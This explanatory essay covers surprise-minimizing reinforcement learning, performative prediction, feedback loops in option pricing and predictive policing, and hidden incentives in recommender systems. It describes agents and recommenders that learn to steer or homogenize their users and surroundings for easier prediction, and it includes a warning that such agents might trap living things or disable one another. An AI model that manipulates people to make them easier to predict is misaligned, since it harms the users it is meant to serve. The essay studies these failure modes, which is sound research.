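In *SMiRL* (short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning"), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built a learning agent whose only reward is predictability. The free-energy principle inspired the method, but the agent treats as normal whatever it has experienced since the current episode began, rather than having a target square or preferred temperature.

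Its reward for reaching a state $s$ is

$$r = \ln p_\theta(s)$$

where $p_\theta$ is a probability model fitted to the agent's record of past states. In the block-stacking game Tetris, the model can be as simple as the share of time that each cell of the board has been full. The reward is surprisal with its sign reversed, so a familiar board earns more than an unusual one. The algorithm runs as follows:

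1. The episode begins with an empty record.
2. The agent chooses an action using the current state, a summary of the record and the time step.
3. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives the log probability that its model gave to that state.
4. The algorithm adds the new state to the record and refits the model.
5. After a batch of episodes, a standard reinforcement-learning method adjusts the policy to collect more reward in total.

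The agent needs the summary in step 2 because the same board earns different rewards at different times, depending on what came before. Without the summary, the rules would seem to change for no reason. The same problem arises when a designer leaves the wear on a lawn out of the state. The summary also lets the agent learn to accept surprises now so that its future is more familiar. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that stands outdoors in changeable weather. Building a shelter puts the robot in unfamiliar states at first, but conditions inside are steadier.

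Once a SMiRL agent's model is accurate, the agent can increase its reward only by changing what happens to it. In the model of Lee and colleagues, by contrast, an agent that knows the odds exactly has a perfect fit, however random the food is. A SMiRL agent that knows a cell is full at random 40% of the time still averages a reward of −0.67 per step. If it can get the cell to be full only 10% of the time, its average improves to −0.33.

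In Tetris, the agent learned to clear rows and eventually played almost perfectly, matching an agent that Berseth and colleagues trained using the game's penalty for losing. It also learned to dodge fireballs in two scenarios from the shooting game Doom. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it. Agents that sought novelty did badly on the same tasks, filling the Tetris board with increasingly varied patterns and making the humanoid jump off the cliff.

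Only some of these skills involve altering the environment. The Tetris agent keeps its board in order, but the Doom agent moves out of the way, and the humanoid mostly controls its own body. In another task, a maze with pursuing enemies, the best strategy was to move to a room the enemies couldn't enter. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to find the room, and succeeded only when Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting new places. Each episode also starts afresh, so the agent's changes to its environment don't accumulate across episodes.

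Berseth and colleagues chose these tasks because disruptions occur in them whatever the agent does. They measured this by comparing the entropy, or variety, of the states that different agents visited. In Tetris, SMiRL's entropy was 11.9 below a random agent's, while a novelty-seeking agent's was only 1.5 above it. In the Atari game Berzerk, SMiRL's was 2.9 below and the novelty-seeking agent's was 17.2 above. SMiRL had little disorder to remove in Berzerk, and Berseth and colleagues expected it to do poorly on most Atari games.

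Someone else can also supply what the agent treats as familiar. When Berseth and colleagues filled the Tetris agent's record in advance with pictures of a checkerboard, the agent arranged its blocks to imitate the pattern.

### The dark room and the disabled sensor

An agent that avoids surprise could find a dark, quiet room and stay there. It could also shut off its own senses, since a blank signal is perfectly predictable. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate both objections as a conversation in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Thornton, speaking as the information theorist, presents a dilemma for the theory that animals minimize surprise. If surprise depends only on how often raw signals occur, the theory implies that animals should sit in the dark. If it depends on the animal's own interpretation of the world, and any interpretation is allowed, the theory becomes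 true by definition.

Friston replies that surprise always depends on a model. The dark room minimises $H(s)$, the entropy of the signals alone, whereas the theory concerns $H(s \mid m)$, their entropy given the creature's model $m$. A creature that expects a rich and changing world will find a dark room surprising and leave, while cave-dwelling animals have evolved to expect the dark. He accepts that this reasoning is circular and compares it to the idea of fitness in natural selection. The philosopher Clark agrees with much of this but worries that the principle fits so many ways of life that it may explain little about any one of them. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as several problems, including whether anyone can specify which niche an agent will move towards.

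For an artificial agent, Friston's reply works only if the designers supply suitable expectations. Bruineberg and colleagues gave their walker a preference for its target, so it had a reason to set out. SMiRL normally starts with no record of the states it has visited, so a dark room would soon become the most familiar place to it. It avoids this problem in Tetris because the blocks keep falling wherever it looks.

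Later experiments confirm that SMiRL agents retreat from unpredictable surroundings when they can. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) put a surprise-minimising agent in a maze where nothing moved, and it learned to stand still. It also scored zero in the Atari game Freeway. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested SMiRL in a world with an empty room and a room full of moving particles. The agent could see only a small area around itself and could freeze any particle it saw. It often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving.

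Rhinehart and colleagues' method, IC2, maintains beliefs about the whole environment, including the parts out of view, and rewards the agent when its current beliefs resemble those it has held so far in the episode. Hiding from moving particles no longer works well, because the agent's beliefs about an unseen particle grow more uncertain as it moves. The agent instead searched for the particles and froze them. In a Doom scenario, it turned around and shot approaching monsters.

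The same reasoning gives a partial answer to the sensor problem. An agent that knows things are moving around it would become less certain about the world if it turned off its sensors, so it has a reason to keep them on. But this holds only if the agent's model includes the moving things. Rhinehart and colleagues train a separate exploring policy to gather experience where the model is inaccurate. Even with this policy, a variant of their method without one term of the reward avoided looking at monsters. It shot those in view, then turned left and right over the area it had just cleared.

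Another agent tested was rewarded for information about the current state. It found the moving objects and watched them without interfering, and in Doom it kept a nearby monster at the centre of its view. Both this agent and IC2 gathered information about the objects, but only IC2 had a reason to stop them, so rewarding an agent for information about its surroundings is not enough to make it control them.

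Rhinehart and colleagues warn that, without safeguards, an agent like IC2 might learn to trap or destroy living things, unless it estimated that cooperating with them would better reduce its uncertainty. Several such robots in one place would probably learn to disable one another. The claim that advanced AI would treat people this way is much larger, and an agent freezing particles is weak evidence for it.

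Other researchers have avoided the dark-room problem by also giving the agent a reason to seek surprise. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) has two policies take turns controlling one agent. The first tries to leave the second in surprising situations, and the second tries to make them predictable again. In the paper's illustration, the second policy learns to lock the door to a room of randomly moving objects so that the first can't take the agent inside.

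Hugessen and colleagues built an agent that chooses at the start of each episode whether to seek or avoid surprise. The agent is rewarded for choosing the option that moves the entropy of its experience further from that of an agent acting at random, so it learns to make its world more or less predictable, depending on which it can do more effectively. On a large map with moving butterflies, it learned to catch them, which made the scene calmer. On a small map, where even a random agent catches most of the butterflies, it learned to leave them alone.

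### Making the world easier to answer questions about

The environment that an agent makes more predictable can include people. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) describes simulations of a controller that uses prices to influence energy use in an office. Adding a small surprise-minimizing (SMiRL) reward (weight 0.12) to the controller's usual energy reward made energy use more consistent. Steady demand may be exactly what a building manager wants, but the controller achieves it by making people's behaviour vary less.

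A system built to answer questions could have a similar incentive. Suppose a company trains a program to forecast traffic and scores it on accuracy, and drivers read the forecasts. The program could improve its score by modelling traffic more accurately, or by giving forecasts that lead drivers into the same routine every day, which would make traffic easier to predict.

Whether training would encourage the second strategy depends on how it assigns credit. In ordinary supervised learning, the program trains on records of past traffic, and each update moves its answer closer to what actually happened. Its answers can't change those records, so training gives no extra credit to a forecast that would simplify traffic. The incentive arises if training is more like SMiRL's. The program's answers would have to reach drivers while it was still learning, and the training method would have to credit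 early answers for the accuracy of later ones. The program would also have to try the simplifying answers often enough to discover that they improve its later accuracy. SMiRL failed at this step when it never found the safe room.

A system that plans ahead might simplify its surroundings even if training had never rewarded it for doing so. If it had come to aim at long-run accuracy, it could work out that a simpler world would be easier to predict. Results from SMiRL and its successors don't show how likely this is, because their designers rewarded predictability from the start.

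## Predictions that change what they predict

A traffic forecaster trained only on past records can change traffic, even though its training doesn't reward it for making traffic simpler. Drivers read its forecasts and choose different roads, and the company later retrains it on the resulting traffic. The forecaster and the drivers can settle into a lasting pattern even though nothing in this loop plans ahead or prefers familiar states. Since 2020, computer scientists have developed a mathematical theory of when this happens.

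*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. One of its examples is a bank that judges a loan applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself false, as when an app tells thousands of drivers that a side road is clear and the road fills up.

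Economists worried about this long before machine learning, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose a pollster forecasts a candidate's share of the vote, and the real share responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so some forecast from 0% to 100% must match the share it produces. The argument gives no method for finding that forecast, and there may be more than one.

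### Stable and optimal models

A predictive model has parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. Once the model is in use, it brings about a distribution of data $D(\theta)$. A loss function $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on a data point $z$. Retraining then chooses whichever model has the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model brought about:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

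Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of success. A model is *performatively stable* if it is already the best one for the data it brings about, so that retraining returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model would bring about:

$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\, \ell(z;\theta) \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

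We can check for stability by comparing models on one fixed set of data, but to check for optimality we have to evaluate each model on the data that its own deployment would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The model forecasts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu + \varepsilon\theta$, where $\mu$ is the coin's natural lean and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. (The full example has a second kind of coin that leans towards tails by the same amounts.) With squared loss, the stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, and the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

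If $\mu$ is 0.15 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, the stable model forecasts a 70% chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 70% of the time. The optimal model forecasts an 80% chance, and the coin lands heads 72.5% of the time. The optimal model overstates the chance of heads, but its higher forecast makes the coin less random, so its average loss is slightly lower, at 0.205 instead of 0.21.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe these as two ways to predict well. A model can *learn*, by fitting the data that exist, or *steer*, by bringing about data that are easier to predict. Retraining involves only learning. It never compares one set of data with another, so it does not reward exaggerating the coin's odds. Searching directly for the optimal model would reward steering, and training a recommender system on its users' long-run behaviour might too.

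A stable model is also easier to recognise than an optimal one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can check stability by retraining on current data and seeing whether performance improves, but can confirm optimality only by working out what data every other model would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data there never give a reason to change the model. A much better model could exist without the developer seeing any sign of it.

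### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the environment doesn't react too strongly. Their theorem uses three constants:

- **Sensitivity, $\varepsilon$.** If two models differ by a distance $d$, the data they bring about differ by at most $\varepsilon d$. The distance between data distributions is the *earth mover's distance*, which treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other.
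- **Smoothness, $\beta$.** If a data point moves by some amount, the slope of the loss with respect to $\theta$ changes by at most $\beta$ times that amount.
- **Strong convexity, $\gamma$.** The loss, as a function of $\theta$, is a bowl that curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative $\gamma$.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, then after $k$ rounds of retraining

$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{\text{PS}}\| \;\le\; \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k} \|\theta_0 - \theta_{\text{PS}}\|$$

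The proof starts with two models a distance $d$ apart. The data that result from deploying them differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Because the loss has curvature of at least $\gamma$, this difference in slope moves its minimum by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$. Retraining therefore brings the two models closer together whenever $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, and repeated retraining makes them converge to the same point.

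For a worked example, suppose a video site forecasts how many minutes the average visitor will watch a video. The higher the forecast, the more prominently the site displays the video and the longer people watch. Let the average outcome be $1 + \varepsilon\theta$ minutes, where $\theta$ is the forecast. With squared loss, $(y - \theta)^2$, the constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the theorem requires $\varepsilon < 1$. The best forecast for a set of outcomes is their average, so each new forecast equals the previous round's average outcome:

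| Round | Forecast ($\varepsilon = 0.5$) | Average outcome | Forecast ($\varepsilon = 1.2$) | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.2 | 3.64 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 3.64 | 5.37 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, each retraining halves the forecast's distance from 2 minutes, where it eventually settles. The forecast is then correct, but it has raised the actual viewing time from 1 minute to 2. Someone who saw only the final data could tell that the model was accurate, but not that it had caused this increase. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, each change is 1.2 times the previous one, so the forecast grows without limit.

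Solving $\theta = 1 + 1.2\theta$ gives one forecast that would confirm itself, −5 minutes. It meets the formal definition of a stable model, but it isn't stable in the ordinary sense, because if the forecast started slightly above or below −5, retraining would move it further away. A cap on the forecast can also make an inaccurate model count as stable. If the site never forecasts more than 10 minutes, retraining raises the forecast to 10 and keeps it there, although visitors now watch for 13. The model counts as stable because it is as good as the cap allows, but its forecast stays 3 minutes too low.

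Self-defeating predictions follow the same equation with a minus sign before the feedback term. If promotion puts people off, so that the average outcome is $1 - 0.5\theta$, successive forecasts are 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625 minutes, and they converge to two thirds of a minute.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing. In their simplest example, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half, and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 0 leads to an outcome of 1, so retraining raises the forecast to 1, which then leads to an outcome of 0. The forecast alternates forever because no stable model exists.

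Real decisions often have cut-offs like this. Schools in Wisconsin, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and their actual chance jumps at that point. A school doesn't want its predictions of failure to come true, so the model's accuracy is a poor measure of whether the programme works.

The basic theory of performative prediction also assumes that the environment has no memory. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. If the video site went back to a forecast of 0, viewing time would return to 1 minute at once. A worn path in a park lasts for a while after people stop using it, but the theory includes no such lasting effects, so a model can be stable without being entrenched.

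### Stability when the feedback is strong

The limit on sensitivity excludes many of the cases that people worry about most. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) remove this limit by letting the developer switch at random between several models. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data that the mixture produced.

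They show that no-regret methods, a large family of ordinary learning methods, produce such mixtures. A method's *regret* is its total loss over $T$ rounds minus that of the best fixed model chosen with hindsight, and a *no-regret* method is one whose regret grows more slowly than $T$. If the developer deploys each model in turn and then picks among all $T$ of them at random, the mixture is stable to within the regret divided by $T$, on average. The proof works for any response by the environment, however strong or abrupt, because no-regret methods guarantee low regret even against an opponent who chooses the data after seeing the model.

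Suppose the developer in the alternating forecast example retrains on all the outcomes so far instead of just the latest one. The forecasts then go 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and approach one half. About half of the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so no fixed forecast would have done better. But the outcomes keep switching between 0 and 1, and the forecast is never close to any of them. So a stable mixture may be only an average over an environment that never settles.

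Farina and Perdomo write that their result explains why common algorithms prevent runaway feedback loops. This is true if a runaway loop is one that always gives the developer a reason to retrain, but not if the concern is how much the predictions change the world. For example, the video forecast stuck at its cap of 10 minutes is stable by their definition, even though viewing time has risen thirteenfold.

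Mixtures are also easier to find than single models. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that, once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is clearly above 1, finding a single stable model belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists think have no fast general solution. The results for mixtures extend to environments where the data also depend on earlier models, and to several developers whose models affect one another's data, such as the makers of competing navigation apps.

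Each model in a mixture has to be deployed before anyone can see how people respond to it. A large social media company may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, therefore count deployments instead of data points. For a convex loss and a model with $d$ parameters, their method finds a mixture that is stable to within $\eta$ after roughly $d \log(1/\eta)$ deployments. With 10 parameters and $\eta = 0.001$, that is about 70 deployments, ignoring constants, whereas ordinary gradient descent is only guaranteed to reach the same stability after about a million. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when $\eta$ is very small. But the number of deployments grows with the number of parameters, so the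 bound is of little use for a billion-parameter model.

The same paper shows that if $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is at most 1, the developer can average the parameters of the models in such a mixture to get a single model that is stable under the old definition. This works even when the ratio is exactly 1, where the original theorem gives no guarantee.

### What retraining favours

Knowing that retraining settles doesn't tell us where it settles. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that it favours whatever part of the outcome does not depend on the model. Suppose that the average outcome for an item $x$ is

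$$a\,q(x) + b\,f_t(x)$$

where $f_t(x)$ is the current forecast and $q(x)$ is a *stable signal*, such as the quality of a video. The weights $a$ and $b$ measure the strength of the signal and of the model's own influence. Developers often add a penalty for large predictions during training. With squared loss and a penalty of strength $\delta$, retraining gives

$$f_{t+1}(x) = \frac{a\,q(x) + b\,f_t(x)}{1+\delta}$$

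This converges whenever the size of $b$ is less than $1 + \delta$, so a large enough penalty can make the forecasts converge however strong the feedback is. In the runaway case above, $b$ was 1.2. With $\delta = 1$, the first three forecasts are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.98, and later ones settle at 1.25.

The penalty makes the forecasts too low. When the forecast is 1.25 minutes, people watch for 2.5. But the final ranking is correct. A video with twice the quality ends up with twice the forecast, even if the first model ranked the two videos in the wrong order. In Hardt's example, clicks on a platform depend 90% on the display ranking and 10% on quality, yet repeated retraining still ends up ranking items by quality.

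That conclusion depends on every item responding equally to promotion. Hardt also analyses the case where the feedback $b$ varies between items, and the final forecast is $a\,q(x)/(1 + \delta - b(x))$. If $a$ and $\delta$ are both 1, the forecast for a video with quality 1 and feedback 1.2 settles at 1.25, while the forecast for a worse video, with quality 0.8 but feedback 1.5, settles at 1.6. Sensational videos may well gain more from a prominent position than careful ones, and retraining would then favour them for reasons other than quality. The theory also assumes that quality stays fixed while the model is in use, but people's tastes may change.

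A developer could use Hardt's equations to detect feedback after two retrainings. If nothing else is changing, $b$ equals the second change in the forecast divided by the first. In the first column of forecasts in the table, the forecast rises by 1 and then by 0.5, so $b$ is 0.5 and the forecast will settle at 2. If tastes or circumstances are also drifting, this ratio mixes their effects with the model's and the method fails.

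### Language models trained on generated text

Language models now write some of the text that later language models learn from. *Model collapse* is the worry that quality will degrade as this cycle repeats and rare words and ideas disappear. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of human writing, and a model trains on a sample of a thousand words. The word has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample. If it is missing, a model that only copied the frequencies in its sample would never produce it, and neither would any later model that learned only from that model's output.

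Hardt treats the loop as another case of a stable signal. Let $P^*$ be the distribution of human text and $P_t$ the distribution that the current model produces. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the new training data is generated, then

$$P_{t+1} - P^* = \lambda\,(P_t - P^*)$$

Even when 90% of the data is model-generated, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by a tenth each round, and falls below 1% of its original size after 44 rounds. The gap still closes if the share of human text falls over time, as long as it doesn't fall too fast.

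Developers usually keep their old data, which slows the process down. If the text they add each round is 10% human-written and 90% generated, the gap shrinks in proportion to $t^{-0.1}$ after $t$ rounds. Each halving of the gap therefore multiplies the total number of rounds by about a thousand. The model still converges, but so slowly that its early errors could last for as long as anyone uses it.

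These results assume unlimited data and a model that fits its data perfectly. If all the training text is generated ($\lambda = 1$), the equation implies that the model never changes. A real model could deteriorate instead, as in the example of the missing word, because each round would draw a limited sample and lose a little more. Hardt's result is therefore a good reason to expect that a steady supply of human text prevents collapse, but it doesn't show that a model trained without one would avoid it. The result also assumes that human text is fixed, although people who talk to chatbots every day may start to think and write differently.

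### Option prices before and after 1987

Some of the best evidence for a prediction that changed its target comes from finance. A call option gives its holder the right to buy shares at a set price, called the strike price, on or before a set date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula, which Robert Merton helped develop, for what an option should cost. All its inputs are easy to observe except the shares' volatility, which is how much their price fluctuates.

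The formula fitted market prices badly at first. An options exchange opened in Chicago in April 1973. According to MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity*, one trader recalled that prices on the first day were 30–40% above the formula's. He phoned Scholes to complain that the model was a joke. Scholes checked it and persuaded him that the market was wrong, and the trader asked his firm for more money to bet on that.

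According to the formula, options on the same shares should all imply the same volatility. Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices, with instructions for finding two options on the same shares that implied different volatilities. The trader would buy the option with the lower implied volatility and sell the other. These trades pushed the two volatilities closer together, which made the formula more accurate.

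Use of the formula also helped to make one of its assumptions true. Black and Scholes had assumed that traders could borrow freely to buy shares, which American regulations forbade. *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) describes how professional options traders later won an exemption, as long as their holdings of shares stayed close to the amounts the formula gave.

The economist Mark Rubinstein measured the fit in the 1970s and again from 1986. Rubinstein (1994), in *Implied Binomial Trees*, took pairs of options that differed only in their strike prices and looked for the single volatility that came closest to explaining both. The error that remained, as a percentage of the options' market prices, was:

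| Period | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1976–78 | about 2% |
| 1986 | 0.7% |
| 1987 | 1.6% |
| 1988 | 7.0% |
| 1990 | 11.2% |
| 1992 | 15.3% |

The first figure comes from options on 30 individual companies, and the others come from S&P 500 index options with widely separated strike prices, so the fall from 2% to 0.7% may not be a real improvement. The rise after 1987 is much larger and comes from a single series.

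The crash of 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500 fell by 20% in a day, came between those measurements. The formula assumes that large sudden falls almost never happen, and under that assumption the fall in index futures that day had a probability of about $10^{-160}$. The formula's users may have made the crash worse. Many large investors had bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy derived from the same theory, which protected them by selling more as prices fell. Their sales pushed prices down further, which triggered more sales. After the crash, traders charged more for options that pay out in a collapse, and option prices have not fit the formula as closely since.

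MacKenzie and Bamford call the loop between selling and falling prices *counterperformativity*, because using the model undermined its assumptions. The same formula was self-fulfilling when traders used it to compare option prices and self-defeating when investors used it as insurance. Portfolio insurance grew during the 1980s boom, partly because shares had risen so far that investors wanted to protect their gains. When a model fits the market well for years, people can therefore come to rely on it in ways that eventually destroy the fit.

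It is uncertain how much of this the formula caused. In *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), MacKenzie and Millo argue that the theory succeeded because markets changed to suit it and traders used it, not because it described an existing pattern in prices. Another explanation is that the formula was correct and traders gradually learned to use it. MacKenzie answers that this would not explain why the fit broke down after 1987. The breakdown shows that the formula was not permanently true of prices, but it doesn't show that traders' use of it produced the earlier fit.

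Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, concludes that the formula played a smaller part, refining what option traders were already doing, and that the new exchanges directly caused the growth in trading. The formula was published at almost the same time as the Chicago exchange opened, so their effects are hard to separate. MacKenzie and Bamford accept this, and add that nobody can be sure how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash. The best evidence for a direct effect is the instruction to buy one option and sell the other, because such trades must narrow the gap that should not exist according to the formula.

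### When only the record changes

Traders who used the Black–Scholes formula changed the prices it was meant to predict. A model can also look right because its use changes the data, while the thing it predicts stays the same. This can happen with predictive policing systems, which use past crime data to decide where to send patrols, because patrols affect which crimes are recorded. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) shows mathematically that such a system can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate.

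Suppose that two areas have equal amounts of crime, but past records list 51 crimes in the first and 49 in the second. Each day, one patrol goes to the area with more recorded crimes and finds one crime there. After 100 days, the records list 151 crimes in the first area and still 49 in the second. Each day's data confirm the choice, so the pattern is stable, but the department never learns that the areas have equal amounts of crime.

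Ensign and colleagues found in their model that crime reports from residents reduce the problem but don't remove it. If residents of each area also report one crime a day, the first area gains two records a day and the second gains one. The first area's share of the records then approaches two thirds, although it has only half the crime.

Ensign and colleagues also show that changing the system's inputs can stop the loop and let the system learn the true crime rates. In the two-area example, the department could count crimes found per patrol, as long as it sent some patrols to both areas. No change to the inputs would have restored option prices to what they were before traders adopted the formula.

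Predictive policing affects residents even if the crime rate stays the same. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) discusses work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac on PredPol, a widely used crime-prediction system that predicted predominantly Black neighbourhoods would be crime hotspots. The resulting arrests became new training data, so the system increased policing in places that were already heavily policed. Patrols might also deter crime, so recorded crime in an area could rise while actual crime fell.

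The theory of performative prediction doesn't distinguish the two kinds of change, because $D(\theta)$ describes only the data. Telling them apart requires a measurement that the model's use doesn't affect. For crime, a survey asking residents whether they have been victims would work better than arrest records. Option prices don't require this check, because the recorded price is what the buyer paid.

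A bank's credit model can change both applicants' credit records and their ability to repay. Some applicants close spare credit lines to improve their scores, which changes their records but not their ability to repay. Others get a high interest rate because of a bad score, and then default because of the rate. When borrowers default as predicted, the bank can't tell from its own data whether they were already likely to default or the high rate caused it. To find out, it would have to lend to some similar applicants at a lower rate and see how many repaid.

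## Recommender systems that change their users

A recommender system is a program that chooses which posts, videos or articles to show each user, often by predicting what that user will click on. Like other predictive models, it can become more accurate by learning about its users or by steering them. For example, a news site could learn which readers like sport and which like politics, or it could show everyone so much politics that the sports fans leave. Ordinary retraining rewards only learning about users, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that other training methods can also reward steering them, even if the designers keep the same measure of success.

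*Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a learning system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing which users stay, for example if sports fans leave, or by changing the interests of those who remain. The shift can be desirable, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake in time.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's score. The incentive is *revealed* if the training method would teach the system that behaviour, and *hidden* if it would not, however long training lasted. For example, driving away sports fans might improve a news site's accuracy next month. A training method that scores each prediction separately never connects today's article with next month's accuracy, so the incentive stays hidden. It is still present, so an engineer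 who changes the training method for an unrelated reason, such as speed, could reveal it without noticing.

The change they tested was *meta-learning*, in which an outer process adjusts how an inner learner learns. In their main example, population-based training, many learners train side by side. Every $T$ steps, the outer process overwrites the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. A learner may be training only for immediate reward, but if its earlier actions happened to make its surroundings easier, it will score well at the next comparison and the outer process will copy it.

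### A game against one's past self

To find out which methods reveal the incentive, Krueger and colleagues built what they call unit tests, environments so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive its training reveals. In one of them, the learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
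|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it passes the test by defecting. Despite its name, cooperation is the failure in this test, because the learner gives up reward now to change its environment for later, as a recommender might do with its users.

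| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method | Passed, with almost no cooperation |
| REINFORCE inside population-based training | Often failed, especially with large populations and short intervals |
| REINFORCE with a second REINFORCE process outside it | Failed, but only if the interval was longer than one step |
| Q-learning, with no outer process | Failed in 10 of 30 runs, from a specially arranged start |

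We would expect an outer process that compares learners over many steps to favour cooperation, but population-based training failed even when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues explain this with five learners that all cooperate and score 0. If one switches to defecting, it scores 1/2, and the outer process replaces another learner with a copy of it. On the next step the original defector scores −1/2, the lowest in the group, because its own earlier defection now lowers its score. If we continue the example without random changes, defection dies out within a few steps.

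Q-learning failed for a related reason. It estimates the average reward for each action. If the previous choice were a coin toss, defecting would average 0 and cooperating would average −1/2. But a learner that usually repeats its previous choice mostly sees defection after defection, which earns −1/2, and cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0. Cooperation can then look as good as defection. In the failed runs, the two estimates stayed close together and the learner kept cooperating most of the time, even in runs of 50,000 steps. These failures occurred only when the learner started with a planted memory of a bad defection and its first step followed cooperation. Otherwise, Q-learning always learned to defect, so the result is little evidence of how often it would fail in practice. But it shows that a learner can pick up a far-sighted habit even when no part of its training accounts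 for future rewards.

The other unit test uses supervised learning. The learner guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. However, guessing above 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other on the next step. A guess just above 0.5 raises the current average squared error by about 0.25, but if the other number has a variance of 1, it also lowers the next step's average squared error by 1. Ordinary training passed this test too, but population-based training with many learners often failed it.

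### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which runs one copy of the environment for each learner and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that improves its surroundings then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. In the example with five learners, a lone defector always arrives where another learner has just cooperated, so it keeps earning 1/2. The cooperator that follows it earns −1, and the outer process replaces that cooperator with a copy of the defector.

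In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, and Q-learning passed every run. The main exception was population-based training with only ten learners and one-step intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy requires many similar environments that don't affect one another, and more learners than there are steps in an interval. It also lowers the score, since a population of defectors averages −1/2 instead of 0. The designers accept that loss, but a company might not want to give up accuracy it could get by changing its users.

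Swapping failed in the experiment closest to a real product, a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and more loyal types visit more often. The recommender picks an article for the top of the page, and the user clicks on something according to their interests. That type of user then becomes more loyal in proportion to how much they like the top article, and more interested in articles of that type.

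Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders with and without population-based training, a form of meta-learning, and repeated the comparison 20 times. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but the user base and the users' interests also changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they began. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The simulation's rules guarantee some change under any training method, so the experiment shows only that population-based training increased it.

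These users become more loyal when they see articles they like, so a more accurate recommender would change them faster however it was trained. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did, and at low accuracy it changed them less.

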